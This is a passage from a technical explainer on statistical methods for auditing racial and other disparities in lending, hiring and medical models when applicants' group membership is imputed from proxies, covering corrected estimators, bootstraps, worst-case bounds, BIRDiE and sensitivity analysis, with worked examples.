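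With poor proxies, the untuned correction can be noisier than the labels alone. Kluger and colleagues therefore multiply both imputed disparities by a weight w, which they choose to minimise the variance. The best weight is the covariance between the true and imputed disparities among labelled people, divided by the sum of the variances of the two imputed disparities. It is 0.92 in the example and would be close to zero for useless proxies. With the best weight and a random labelled sample,

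variance / variance with labels alone = 1 − (1 − labelled share) × r²

where r is the correlation between each person's contributions to the true and imputed disparities. In large samples, this can never make the interval wider than labels alone would.

In the example, r is 0.57, which makes the 500 labelled and 9,500 imputed records together as informative as about 730 labels alone. Even unlimited unlabelled applications would raise that only to about 745. Better proxies would help more. If they raised r to 0.9, the same file would be as informative as about 2,170 labels.

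### A bootstrap that can refit the imputation model

The auditor can get an interval without calculating V or R. The simplest version uses an imputation model that she did not fit to these labels, such as BISG:

1. Draw 10,000 people with replacement from the whole file, keeping each person's proxies, output and any label together.
2. Calculate the true disparity among the labelled people drawn, and the imputed disparity among the labelled and unlabelled people separately.
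3. Combine the three figures, using the same w in every draw.
4. Repeat 2,000 times and take the middle 95% of the results.

She does not need to redraw the imputation sample, as she would in the dual bootstrap. The model may have errors because its training sample was small, but she uses the labelled applicants to measure and correct the effect of those errors too.

The simple version can fail if she fitted the model to the same 500 labels. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) explains that prediction errors then look too small, which makes the intervals too narrow. In the extreme case, the model memorises the race of all 500 labelled people, so the measured error is zero and the correction does nothing for the other 9,500.

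She can avoid this by cross-fitting within each draw, keeping all copies of a person in the same fold. Each model imputes race for the labelled fold it was not fitted on and for the unlabelled people, and she averages the corrected disparities across folds. Because she refits the models in every draw, the interval reflects how they vary.

Kluger and colleagues' proof covers the simple version, with fixed predictions, but not refitting the model. Refitting is most plausibly valid for a logistic regression with few coefficients. For a random forest, the doubts about the dual bootstrap apply here too. It is safer to fit the model on half the labels and correct the estimate with the other half, although this leaves only 250 labels for the correction.

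An auditor who labels whole households or ZIP codes should resample those same units, as with the dual bootstrap. If the unlabelled file is very large, she can save time by drawing its estimates from a normal distribution with the right variance instead of resampling the file. Kluger and colleagues prove that this shortcut also works.

The method was tested in seven experiments on real data. The one most like an audit measured how income varied with disability and age among Californians in a US census survey. Each simulated file had 6,000 people, about 1,000 of them with known disability status, and a model trained on the previous year's survey imputed it for the rest. Across the seven experiments, the 90% intervals contained the true value about 90% of the time or slightly more often. The uncorrected estimates were sometimes wrong by a third or more, and the error was often not toward zero.

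### What other corrections assume

The estimator above makes no assumption about how the proxies err. Corrections that use only the proxies' error rates must assume that the errors are unrelated to the output, and some methods make a similar assumption even though they use people whose labels and outputs are both known.

According to Kluger and colleagues, this is true of a method that Fong and Tyler published in 2021. The method needs the same condition as the regression estimator, and that condition doesn't hold in the two-neighbourhood example. Regression calibration, an older method with the same assumption, would give the regression estimate of −43.3 points.

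In 2020, Yang and colleagues used one tree of a random forest as the imputed variable and other trees to correct its errors, with labelled data to choose among them. Their theory for continuous variables assumes that a tree's errors are unrelated to the true value. That assumption cannot hold for yes-or-no labels, because anyone wrongly labelled 0 must really be a 1. The method still reduced the bias in their simulations.

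Multiple imputation fills in the missing labels several times. The auditor fits a model for race to the labelled people, draws a plausible set of coefficients, and assigns each unlabelled person a race at random from the resulting probabilities. She repeats this to make, say, 20 complete files, calculates the disparity in each and averages the results. Rubin's rules then give the variance:

total variance = average variance within a file + (1 + 1/20) × variance between files

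The imputation model must include the lender's decision. If it uses only the neighbourhood, imputed race is unrelated to approval within each neighbourhood, and the estimate from the unlabelled people is again −15.6 points. If it also uses the decision, the probability of being Black in Eastside is 77% for approved applicants and 83% for rejected ones, and the bias disappears. In a large file, the standard error within a completed file would be about 0.93 points and the standard deviation between completed files about 3.3. The total standard error would then be about 3.5 points, close to that of the corrected estimate.

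This result depends on correctly modelling race given the proxies and the output, which is easy with two neighbourhoods but hard with thousands of names and addresses. Kluger and colleagues cite experiments by Proctor and colleagues in which, in some cases, nominal 95% intervals from multiple imputation contained the true value less than 80% of the time.

Economists have developed corrections closer to prediction-powered inference. In *Large Language Models*, Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan (2024) treat the language model that produces the labels as a black box. They assume that the researcher has a measurement she trusts but can afford to collect only for a small validation sample. In their applications to finance and politics, changing the model or prompt could alter the size, sign and significance of uncorrected estimates. An auditor who uses a language model to guess race from names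 could use a small sample with self-reported race for validation.

Carlson and Dell (2025), in *A Unifying Framework for Robust and Efficient Inference with Unstructured Data*, give a formula that applies directly to group averages. Let s be the probability that the auditor labels a person, and L be 1 if she did and 0 otherwise. She replaces each person's group membership with

Ã = pi + (L / s) × (A − pi)

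and calculates

Black average = [sum of Ã × Y] / [sum of Ã]

For the White average she uses 1 − Ã. With s at 0.05, an unlabelled Eastside applicant has an Ã of 0.8, a labelled Black one has 0.8 + 20 × 0.2 = 4.8, and a labelled White one has 0.8 − 20 × 0.8 = −15.2. These values are weights rather than probabilities, and they average out to the right answer over many people. For a rare group, however, the sum of Ã can be close to zero or even negative, which makes the estimate useless.

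Carlson and Dell assume that labelling reveals each person's true group. They also assume that everyone has some chance of being labelled, that the auditor knows this chance, and that it depends only on recorded characteristics. Under these conditions, bad predictions widen the interval but do not bias the estimate in large samples. If the auditor has to estimate the labelling probabilities, she also needs fairly accurate models of race and of who gets labelled.

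Their theory also allows the imputation model to use the output. This could create a false disparity in an uncorrected estimate, but the labelled sample corrects any such distortion, and the extra information can improve precision. In the two-neighbourhood example, using the output reduces the standard error by less than 0.01 points, because the decision adds little information about race once the neighbourhood is known.

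### When people choose whether to disclose

All these guarantees fail if the labelled people are those who volunteered their race. *Co-designing for Compliance* (2026), a paper on monitoring hiring systems, describes it as nearly impossible for applicants' decisions to donate sensitive data to be unrelated to their characteristics. Reweighting can help if donation depends only on recorded characteristics, such as education, but the problem is harder if donation depends on the protected attribute itself.

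Suppose the lender asks all 10,000 applicants for their race after telling them its decision. White applicants answer 10% of the time whatever the decision. Black applicants answer 10% of the time if approved and 5% if rejected. On average, the lender gets these answers:

| | Black, approved | Black, rejected | White, approved | White, rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eastside | 200 | 100 | 60 | 40 |
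| Westside | 70 | 15 | 320 | 80 |

Among the 885 people who answer, the true disparity is 70.1 − 76.0 = −5.9 points and the imputed disparity is −9.2. The auditor concludes that imputation overstates the gap by 3.3 points and corrects the estimate from −15.6 to −12.3. The real disparity is −22, so the correction moves the estimate further from it. A larger file would only narrow the interval around −12.3.

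If the response rate depended only on neighbourhood, she could fix the problem by weighting the answers. With response rates of 4% in Eastside and 8% in Westside, she would count each Eastside answer 25 times and each Westside answer 12.5 times. But she cannot tell from the data whether race also affects the response rate, because she does not know the race of the people who did not respond.

Tomar tested whether missing labels change which bias-reduction method an audit recommends, using four prediction tasks built from US census survey data. Labels were removed either at random or depending on group, with members of the largest race-and-sex group four times as likely to keep theirs as everyone else. With a target of 10% of labels kept, the recommendation changed in 42.2% of cases when labels were missing at random and 44.6% when the loss depended on group. Rerunning the audit with complete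 labels and a different random seed changed it more often, in 53.8% of cases, though the reruns also used different samples of people.

Tomar hid labels only while training and adjusting the models, and used everyone's true group to measure the disparities. An auditor with missing labels cannot do that, so the result does not show that selective disclosure is harmless for a disparity estimate. Tomar recommends that audits report how many labels are missing and whether the rate differs by group. New York City's Local Law 144 already requires bias audits of hiring tools to state how many people have an unknown demographic category.

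The auditor can fix this by choosing whom to label with known probabilities and then getting answers from nearly everyone she chose. Random selection alone is not enough, because she knows the probability that each person is asked but not the probability that they answer. If 300 of 500 people reply, she could pick 50 of the other 200 at random, pursue them by phone or through records that include race, and count each of them four times. The guarantee then depends on reaching those 50. If she asks people before the decision, a rejection can't discourage them from answering, although those who expect to be rejected may still decline.

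### Collecting labels privately

People may be more willing to answer if nobody can see their individual reply. *Co-designing for Compliance* proposes multi-party computation, in which several organisations calculate a result together without revealing their inputs. In a simple version, an applicant's answer of 1, meaning Black, becomes two random-looking numbers that add up to 1, such as 57 and −56, and each organisation receives one of them. Each organisation adds up its numbers for approved applicants, and the sum of the two totals is the number of approved Black applicants.

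This suits the corrected estimate, which needs only the totals of A and A × Y among labelled people, plus quantities the auditor already has. Totals for very small groups can still reveal information about individuals, and disclosure is still selective if some people continue to refuse.

With randomised response, a much older technique, each person adds the noise themselves. They flip a coin in private and answer truthfully on heads. On tails, they flip again and answer according to the second flip. An answer of "Black" then reveals little about any one person, but the auditor can recover the true share as twice the reported share minus 0.5. Carlson and Dell's approach can accommodate errors in the labels if their form is known, as it is here. However, with 500 such answers, the standard error in the two-neighbourhood example rises from 3.4 to 8.2 points, and the auditor would need almost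 six times as many people to bring it back down to 3.4.

### How many labels a small group needs

Carlson and Dell suggest starting with a couple of hundred labels for a yes-or-no variable and prioritizing the quality of the labels over their number. In the two-neighbourhood example, 200 labels give a corrected standard error of 5.4 points. If a group makes up 1% of applicants, a random sample of 200 labelled applicants would include about two of its members.

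As with the imputation sample, what matters is the number of labelled group members. If the lender approves about 60% of a group, a 95% interval for its approval rate extends 10 points to either side with 92 labelled members and 5 points with 369. The total number of random labels depends on how common the group is:

| Group's share of applicants | Labels for ±10 points | Labels for ±5 points |
|---|---|---|
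| 12% | 770 | 3,100 |
| 1% | 9,200 | 36,900 |
| 0.6% | 15,400 | 61,500 |

These figures are based on the labels alone. Adding imputed data can shrink them to as little as 1 − r² times their size, but the reduction is small for the rare groups that proxies identify poorly.

An auditor who wants to detect a gap needs more labels than the first column suggests. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point gap between a small group and a much larger one, she needs about 188 labelled members of the small group. *A Brief Tutorial on Sample Size Calculations for Fairness Audits* (2023) gives sample-size formulas for gaps in outputs and in error rates, and advises treating the results as rough approximations. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) comes with an R package, pppower, for planning studies that combine labels with predictions.

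An auditor can use her labels more efficiently by sampling more heavily from people whose group is hardest to predict. Carlson and Dell show that the ideal probability of labelling a person is proportional to the typical size of the prediction error for that person. For group membership, this is roughly √(pᵢ × (1 − pᵢ)), where pᵢ is the predicted probability that person i belongs to the group.

Suppose 1,000 of a lender's 100,000 applicants belong to a small group. Of these, 800 are among the 2,000 applicants with distinctive names, each of whom has a 40% probability of membership. The other 200 are among the remaining 98,000. The formula makes applicants with distinctive names 11 times as likely to be labelled as the rest, so they receive 181 of 1,000 labels. The auditor can expect to find about 74 members of the group, rather than the 10 expected from labelling applicants at random. The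 standard error of the group's approval rate is about 8 percentage points, compared with about 13 for random labelling with the same correction and about 15 for random labelling without it.

However, fewer than two of those 74 members would come from the 98,000 people without distinctive names, and each would count about 120 times. One extra approval or rejection among them could move the estimate by several points, so a normal interval would be unreliable.

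If the auditor uses all 1,000 labels on the distinctive names, the other 200 members have no chance of being labelled, and the auditor cannot tell whether the lender treats them differently. Carlson and Dell warn about the same mistake among researchers who check only documents that contain certain keywords and then draw conclusions about all documents.

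## Intervals when no one's group is known

An auditor who cannot learn the race of any of the lender's applicants has no direct way to measure the error from imputation. She still has the applicants' proxies and decisions, and an imputation sample or census table that links the proxies to race. She can report every disparity consistent with this information. She can also replace the usual assumption with another, or show how the estimated disparity changes as the assumption changes.

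### Worst-case bounds

Kallus, Mao and Zhou (2019) proved in *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination* that two such datasets, however large, generally do not determine the disparity. If some people's proxies leave both their race and the decision uncertain, more than one disparity fits the data.

In the first version of the two-neighbourhood example, the auditor knows that 800 of Eastside's 1,000 applicants are Black and that the lender approved 520 people there, but not how many of those 520 are Black. The number must be between 320 and 520, because the lender rejected only 480 people and so must have approved at least 320 of the 800 Black applicants. In Westside, 200 applicants are Black, and the lender approved 780 people and rejected 220, so it could have rejected anywhere from none to all of the Black applicants.

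| | Fewest Black approvals | Most Black approvals |
|---|---|---|
| Eastside | 320 of 800 | 520 of 800 |
| Westside | 0 of 200 | 200 of 200 |
| All Black applicants | 32% | 72% |
| All White applicants | 98% | 58% |
| **Disparity** | **−66 points** | **+14 points** |

The White rates follow from the total of 1,300 approvals. The range contains the true disparity of −22 points, as well as the weighted (−15.6), thresholded (−26) and regression (−43.3) estimates. Without another assumption, the data give no reason to prefer one of these figures over the others.

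The general formula uses a(Z), the approval rate among people with proxies Z. Among these people, the share who are both Black and approved is at least the larger of 0 and pi(Z) + a(Z) − 1, and at most the smaller of pi(Z) and a(Z). Averaging the lowest shares over all applicants gives the lowest possible value of J, the share of all applicants who are Black and approved. Averaging the highest shares gives the highest value. Then

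disparity = (J − p × average Y) / (p(1 − p))

In the example, J is between 0.16 and 0.36, p is 0.5 and the average of Y is 0.65, so the bounds on the disparity are again −0.66 and +0.14. Kallus and colleagues prove that these bounds are as tight as possible, because every disparity between them is consistent with the data.

Some of those disparities are hard to believe. The disparity would be −66 points only if the lender approved every White applicant in Eastside and rejected every Black applicant in Westside. But the auditor needs outside knowledge to rule that out.

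The range shrinks to a single point if the proxies always reveal either the person's race or the decision. In the earlier example of a lender that approves everyone in a rich neighbourhood and no one in a poor one, address determines the decision, so the gap must be exactly 40 points. The same holds for an AI system that always gives the same output for the same inputs, if the auditor's proxies include all those inputs.

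### Confidence intervals around the bounds

The auditor has to estimate pi(Z) and a(Z), so the end points of the range are uncertain too. Kallus and colleagues extend the range by 1.96 standard errors at each end:

interval = [low end − 1.96 × its standard error, high end + 1.96 × its standard error]

In large samples, this interval contains the whole range at least 95% of the time. Suppose the auditor has 2,000 applicants and an imputation sample of 200 people, half from each neighbourhood. The estimate of each end of the range then has a standard error of about 6.3 points, and the interval runs from about −78 to +26. If she knew the Black shares exactly, the interval would run from −70 to +18. With unlimited data of both kinds, it would still run from −66 to +14.

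An auditor could also use a dual bootstrap and recalculate both ends of the range in each draw. The interval would run from the 2.5th percentile of the low ends to the 97.5th percentile of the high ends. This captures sampling and imputation uncertainty without treating the width of the range as random error.

However, the bootstrap can fail where the formula switches from one expression to another. The low end uses the larger of 0 and pi + a − 1, and in Westside the second expression is 0.2 + 0.78 − 1 = −0.02. With 100 labelled people there, the estimate of that expression has a standard error of about 0.04, so it is above zero in roughly a third of samples. Taking the larger value keeps these positive estimates but replaces negative ones with 0, so the estimated low end is on average about 1.7 points too high, which makes the range too narrow.

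Resampling does not reliably reproduce this behaviour. If 24 of the 100 labelled people in Westside happen to be Black, about two-thirds of the bootstrap draws are above zero, compared with a third of fresh samples. Kallus and colleagues assume that such ties do not occur, which is reasonable for a continuous proxy such as income. With only a few neighbourhoods, a tie or near-tie is a real risk.

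The auditor can fix this by using zero as the minimum for Westside whatever the estimate, because zero is always a valid minimum for the share of people who are Black and approved. The range may then be slightly too wide, but its end points change smoothly with the data. She should use separate data to choose the expression, so that chance errors do not influence the choice.

For machine-learning models, Kallus and colleagues use corrections and cross-fitting like those of Escanciano and Pérez-Izquierdo. With these methods, the models' errors need only shrink faster than one over the fourth root of the sample size, provided the proxies rarely produce near-ties.

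### How much better proxies help

The width of the range has a simple form. For people with the same proxies, the gap between the highest and lowest share who are Black and approved equals the smallest of pi, 1 − pi, a and 1 − a. Therefore

width = average of the smallest of (pi, 1 − pi, a, 1 − a) / (p(1 − p))

The smallest figure is 0.2 in both neighbourhoods, so the range is 0.2 / 0.25, or 80 points wide. Proxies that identified race correctly 90% of the time could still leave a range of 40 points. To narrow the range to 10 points, they would have to be right 97.5% of the time, unless the decisions were easy to predict from the proxies.

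BIFSG is much less accurate than that. In Xin and colleagues' North Carolina data, it mislabelled 13.6% of the Black and White voters it classified as Black or White. If its probabilities were correct for those voters, the range for a lender with similar applicants could be about 71 points wide.

Kallus and colleagues found similarly wide ranges for mortgages. They took 14,903 applications from 2011 and 2012 by White, Black, and Asian and Pacific Islander applicants with incomes up to $100,000, hid the applicants' race, and used county, income or both as proxies. Every range contained the true disparity, but every confidence interval included zero. Sampling error was small, so more applications would not have narrowed the intervals much. Adding income to county hardly narrowed the range either.

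The range for the income proxy narrows under the added assumption that the link between race and approval changes only gradually with income. It then suggests that White applicants had a higher approval rate than Black applicants or about the same one. The data cannot confirm the assumption, because no record includes both a person's race and the decision.

Their second case had much better proxies. Doses of the blood thinner warfarin vary widely, and the researchers audited a model that recommends a high or low dose. The data covered 4,891 White, Black and Asian patients whose correct doses were known. They compared true positive rates, the share of patients needing a high dose for whom the model recommended one. Their proxies for race were genetic variants that affect the dose, current medications, or both.

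With the genetic variants, the range was entirely below zero for Asian patients compared with everyone else, so the model served them worse regardless of the unknown details. Adding medications also showed that Black patients had a higher true positive rate than everyone else. The genetic variants work well because they predict both race and dose. But even with both proxies, the comparison between White and Black patients alone remained unclear.

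With three or more groups, an extreme gap for one pair limits the gaps possible for others, so the auditor cannot treat the pairs' ranges as independent. Kallus and colleagues use linear programming to find which combinations of gaps are possible.

### Bounds from a model and a census table

An outside auditor may have access to the model but no records of its decisions. Ramineni, Rahmani and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Internal Data*, consider a bank whose model approves loans based on savings and occupation. The bank's records show how savings vary with occupation, and a census table shows how ethnicity varies with occupation, but neither shows how savings vary with ethnicity among people in the same occupation.

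The researchers construct many combinations of savings, occupation and ethnicity that fit the available tables, run the bank's model on each and record the disparity. With three yes-or-no variables, only two numbers remain free, so they try 100 values of each, which gives up to 10,000 combinations. (For a difference in approval rates, the corners of this grid are enough to find the range, because the disparity changes linearly with both numbers.)

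The method's range contained the true disparity in all 25,000 simulated scenarios, most of which had mismatches between the bank's records and the census table. The ranges were wide, however, averaging 57 points. The average disparity across all the combinations was nearly unbiased over the whole set of scenarios, but it typically missed by about 15 points in a single scenario, so it is a poor substitute for the range.

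Ranges can still be useful when they are wide. Ramineni and colleagues audited a model that predicts income on the census-based Adult dataset and compared its results for women and men. All the possible ratios were below 0.8, which US employment regulators treat as a possible sign of discrimination. The method treats the tables used to build the ranges as exact, so an auditor using samples would have to widen the ranges. The number of combinations also grows exponentially with the number of variables, and the researchers tested only three variables.

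### BIRDiE: comparing surnames within an area

To get a single estimate, the auditor has to assume something about how race, proxies and decisions are related. McCartan and colleagues compare surnames within an area using Bayesian Instrumental Regression for Disparity Estimation (BIRDiE), which assumes that surname is unrelated to the output among people who share the same race, area and other recorded characteristics.

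Under this assumption, the approval rate for people with surname s in area g is

approval rate(s, g) = pi(s, g) × Black rate(g) + (1 − pi(s, g)) × White rate(g)

BISG supplies pi, and the auditor can calculate the approval rates on the left from her file. The two rates on the right are unknown but the same for every surname in the area, so two surnames with different values of pi are enough to find them.

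Suppose each neighbourhood in the example has two sets of surnames:

| | Share of applicants | Probability of being Black | Approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eastside, first set | 2/3 | 0.9 | 51% |
| Eastside, second set | 1/3 | 0.6 | 54% |
| Westside, first set | 1/2 | 0.3 | 77% |
| Westside, second set | 1/2 | 0.1 | 79% |

In Eastside, the approval rate falls by 3 points as the probability of being Black rises by 0.3. This implies approval rates of 50% for Black applicants and 60% for White applicants there, a gap of −10 points. The same calculation for Westside gives 70% and 80%. Weighting these rates by where each group lives gives 54% for Black applicants and 76% for White applicants, a disparity of −22 points. This method applies the regression estimator within each neighbourhood, so differences between neighbourhoods no longer distort it.

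But it is much less precise, because surnames vary less within a neighbourhood than race does. With 2,000 applicants and known probabilities, its standard error is about 5.6 points, compared with 1.2 for the weighted estimate.

Solving the equations directly can also give approval rates below 0% or above 100%, particularly in small areas. BIRDiE avoids this with a statistical model of the output given race and area, which the auditor can fit in repeated steps:

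1. Start with a guess at each race's approval rate in each area.
2. Update every applicant's probability of being Black, using their decision as well as their name and address.
3. Recalculate the approval rates, weighting each applicant by the updated probabilities.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the rates stop changing.

For example, an approved Eastside applicant from the first set of surnames starts with a probability of 0.9. If the current guesses are 50% and 60%, the updated probability is 0.9 × 0.5 / (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.6) = 0.88. This is the expectation-maximisation (EM) algorithm, a standard method for data with missing values.

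The auditor also has to decide how much the model lets approval rates differ between areas. The simplest model gives each race one rate everywhere, which would be wrong for the example. A model that estimates every area separately is unreliable where few people live. McCartan and colleagues recommend a compromise that pulls the estimates for small areas towards the overall pattern and uses facts about each area, such as its racial make-up.

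### How well BIRDiE works

In a test on one million North Carolina voters, BIRDiE reportedly cut the error in estimates of racial differences in party registration by up to 84%. It cut the error for the gap in Democratic registration between Black and White voters by about 80%, but the preferred model's estimate was still 6.1 points too low. Fitting that model took at most 23 seconds on a laptop.

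With so many voters, nearly all of the remaining error is bias. A narrow interval around BIRDiE's estimate would therefore still miss the truth.

Part of the bias could come from surnames that reveal more than race. To check this, McCartan and colleagues used 1930 census records and lists of Asian surnames to sort voters' surnames into nine groups by likely origin. Among voters of the same race in the same county, these groups were only weakly correlated with party registration, at around 0.01. Adding the groups to the model changed the estimated registration rates by an average of one percentage point and a maximum of 3.6, so they probably explain little of the bias.

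They also applied BIRDiE to 17 million US tax returns for 2019 and estimated that 10.6% of White filers claimed the home mortgage interest deduction, compared with 6.5% of Black filers and 4.6% of Hispanic filers. The tax agency does not collect race, so these estimates cannot be checked against true figures.

### When the system reads names

The surname assumption fails if names affect the output directly. This could happen with a language model that screens job applications without removing the names, or with a lending model that uses features derived from names.

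Even a small direct effect of surnames on approval can distort the estimated gap. Suppose the lender's model lowers the approval rate for Eastside's first set of surnames from 51% to 48%, whatever the applicant's race, while the rate for the second set stays at 54%. BIRDiE attributes the 6-point difference to race and estimates a gap of −20 points between Black and White neighbours, when the real gap is −11.3. Surnames differ only moderately in how strongly they predict race, so the calculation magnifies any direct effect of a name.

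In this situation, the weighted estimator may be better if the proxies include everything the decision-maker sees. McCartan and colleagues give the example of a manager who sees only job applications on paper. If the manager sees them without names, BIRDiE's assumption becomes more believable.

The assumption can also fail because of indirect links through national origin, or because of the use of first names, which may reflect parents' income or education. Auditors can add groups of surnames to the model, as in the North Carolina test, and see whether the estimates change. An auditor with direct access to an AI system could also change only the name on an application and see whether the output changes.

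### What BIRDiE's intervals leave out

The EM algorithm gives an estimate without a standard error. For the simpler models, McCartan and colleagues alternate between drawing a race for each person and drawing the output rates for each race. For other models with few parameters, they suggest bootstrapping the EM algorithm.

Both options treat the BISG probabilities as fixed. They account for uncertainty about which applicants are Black, given those probabilities, and for the limited size of the audit file, but not for errors in the census tables that produced the probabilities. The bootstrap option is therefore a single bootstrap, even though it reruns a complicated model in every draw.

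An auditor could run a dual bootstrap by drawing new racial make-ups for the areas from the Census Bureau's variance replicates, recalculating BISG, and then rerunning the EM algorithm on a resampled audit file. No one appears to have tested this combination. It would be most useful in an audit concentrated in a few areas.

BISG errors can also bias the estimate. BIRDiE depends on differences in pi between surnames, so an error that widens those differences changes the estimated gap between neighbours, while one that raises pi equally for everyone in an area does not. Suppose BISG gives Eastside's two sets of surnames probabilities of 0.9 and 0.6, but the true values are 0.9 and 0.7. The approval rates then differ by 2 points instead of 3, and BIRDiE estimates a gap of −6.7 points instead of −10.

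McCartan and colleagues provide a formula for the most that small errors in the probabilities could shift the estimate, given an assumed total size for those errors. They advise trying several sizes, since the shift may not disappear as the file grows. They also recommend checking the results with a small survey that asks people their race, if the auditor can run one.

### Assuming a range of errors

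An auditor who does not want to rely on the surname assumption can use a sensitivity analysis. She chooses a range for the quantity she cannot measure and reports the disparity across that range.

For the weighted estimator, the missing quantity is the gap between Black and White people with the same proxies. In the two-neighbourhood example, the disparity is −15.6 points plus 0.64 times that gap, if the gap is the same in both neighbourhoods:

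| Assumed gap between neighbours (points) | Disparity (points) |
|---|---|
| −20 | −28.4 |
| −10 | −22.0 |
| 0 | −15.6 |
| +10 | −9.2 |
| +20 | −2.8 |
| +24.4 | 0 |

As the last row shows, there would be no disparity only if the lender approved Black applicants 24.4 points more often than their White neighbours. Readers who find this absurd can accept that Black applicants have a lower approval rate overall, even if they disagree about the size of the difference.

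The auditor still needs to add sampling and imputation uncertainty. Suppose she considers gaps from −20 to +20 points plausible and has 2,000 applicants. If she treats the Black shares as known, the 95% interval runs from −30.8 to −0.4 and excludes zero. If she estimated the shares from 200 labelled people and accounts for the uncertainty in those estimates, it runs from −30.8 to +3.2. The upper end moves more because an error in the shares affects both the weighted estimate and the correction for the gap, and the two effects add together at that end.

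### Error rates

*De-Biasing the Bias* (Wastvedt, Snoke and colleagues, 2024) extends sensitivity analysis to error rates such as false negative and false positive rates. The method requires each person's true outcome and the model's prediction for them, but not their race.

Suppose a screening model misses 300 of 1,000 patients who have a disease. The average probability of being Black is 0.55 among the missed patients and 0.45 among the 700 it detects. Weighting by these probabilities gives

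Black false negative rate = 165 / (165 + 315) = 34.4%

White false negative rate = 135 / (135 + 385) = 26.0%

The estimated gap is 8.4 points, but the average probability of being Black may be too high among missed patients and too low among detected ones. If each average could be off by up to 0.03, the gap could be anywhere from 3.4 to 13.5 points. The gap would disappear if the true Black share were 50% among both missed and detected patients, which would require errors of 0.05 in opposite directions.

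In general, write e1 for the average of pi − A among the people who count towards the rate (here, the missed patients) and e2 for its average among the others in the comparison (the detected patients). Then

bias = [(1 − W) × T × e1 − W × (1 − T) × e2] / q

W is the weighted rate for the group, T is the rate for everyone, and q is the group's true share of the people in the comparison. For false negative rates, q is the share of people with the disease who belong to the group. The auditor may be able to find this share in published health statistics.

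The same formula also applies to approval rates. In the two-neighbourhood example, e1 is 0.025 among approved applicants and e2 is −0.046 among rejected ones. With W at 0.572, T at 0.65 and q at 0.5, the bias in the Black approval rate is 3.2 points, the difference between the weighted estimate of 57.2% and the true rate of 54%.

To build an interval, Wastvedt and colleagues resample the audit file and calculate the corrected rate for every pair of errors considered plausible. For each pair, they take the middle 95% of the results. The final interval runs from the lowest of the lower limits to the highest of the upper limits. In large samples, it contains the true rate at least 95% of the time, provided that the true errors are within the assumed range. (The paper adds the estimated bias to the weighted rate, although its own definition requires subtracting it. This does not matter if the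 assumed errors are symmetric around zero.)

The auditor also has to decide which errors the range covers. Resampling the audit file is enough if the range covers the total error in the probabilities she used, including error from a small imputation sample. If it covers only systematic error, she also needs a dual bootstrap.

The assumed range is the weak point of the method. In most of the researchers' simulations with moderate errors, a range of ±0.03 was wide enough. But it would have been too narrow for the two-neighbourhood example, where the largest disparity it allows is −21.1 points and the true disparity is −22. BISG identifies American Indian, Alaska Native and multiracial people much less accurately than it identifies larger groups, so their ranges should be wider.

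Wastvedt and colleagues also derive a bound that does not require the auditor to choose a range. For approval rates, it depends on how far the average imputed probability is from the group's true share of applicants. It relies on a further assumption, which holds if e1 and e2 have the same sign. But when the probabilities are right on average, the two errors must have opposite signs or both be zero. In the two-neighbourhood example, the bound on the bias is therefore zero, although the actual bias is 3.2 points. Matching averages are thus not evidence that the estimated disparity is right.

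The researchers applied the sensitivity analysis to a model that predicts osteoporosis diagnoses after fractures, using a test set of 100,000 drawn from the records of women on Medicare. They considered errors of 5%, 10% and 20% of each group's share, and errors based on the measured accuracy of BISG and BIFSG. Some differences in false positive rates remained even with large errors in imputed race, provided those errors were unrelated to errors in the model's predictions. When the two kinds of error were perfectly related and the errors in imputed race were 20%, the intervals for all four groups overlapped.

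Wastvedt and colleagues consider the unrelated case more likely because they see no reason for osteoporosis to be linked to having an unusual name for one's race or living where few people share one's race. This reasoning is not quite enough to dismiss the more cautious intervals, because if White women get osteoporosis more often than Black women with similar names and addresses, the imputed probabilities will overstate the Black share of patients with the disease.

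### The study of US tax audits

The weighted and regression estimators can serve as the two ends of a bracket, which is a middle option between worst-case bounds and a single estimate. Elzayn and colleagues introduced this bracket in their study of US tax audits. McCartan and colleagues mention that study, along with the bounds of Kallus and colleagues, as an example of reporting a range. In the two-neighbourhood example, the bracket is about a third as wide as the worst-case range, but the auditor has to know the signs of two covariances.

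Worst-case bounds would be especially unhelpful for tax audits, because audits are rare. Suppose the agency audits 5 in every 1,000 taxpayers, 10% of taxpayers are Black, and the proxies leave some real doubt about everyone's race. Anywhere from none to all of the audits could have fallen on Black taxpayers. The Black audit rate could therefore be anything from 0% to 5%, with the rate for everyone else falling from 0.56% to 0% as the Black rate rises.

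An auditor can put a confidence interval around the bracket by calculating a dual-bootstrap interval for each estimator and reporting the range from the lowest limit to the highest. In the example, with 2,000 applicants and 200 labelled people, this range is −53.8 to −11.8 points. Ignoring imputation uncertainty would narrow it to −50.0 to −13.2 points.

In the tax study, the dual bootstrap barely increased the standard errors, which were already tiny, so an interval around the bracket is hardly wider than the bracket. Whether the interval contains the true disparity therefore depends almost entirely on whether the researchers have the signs right.
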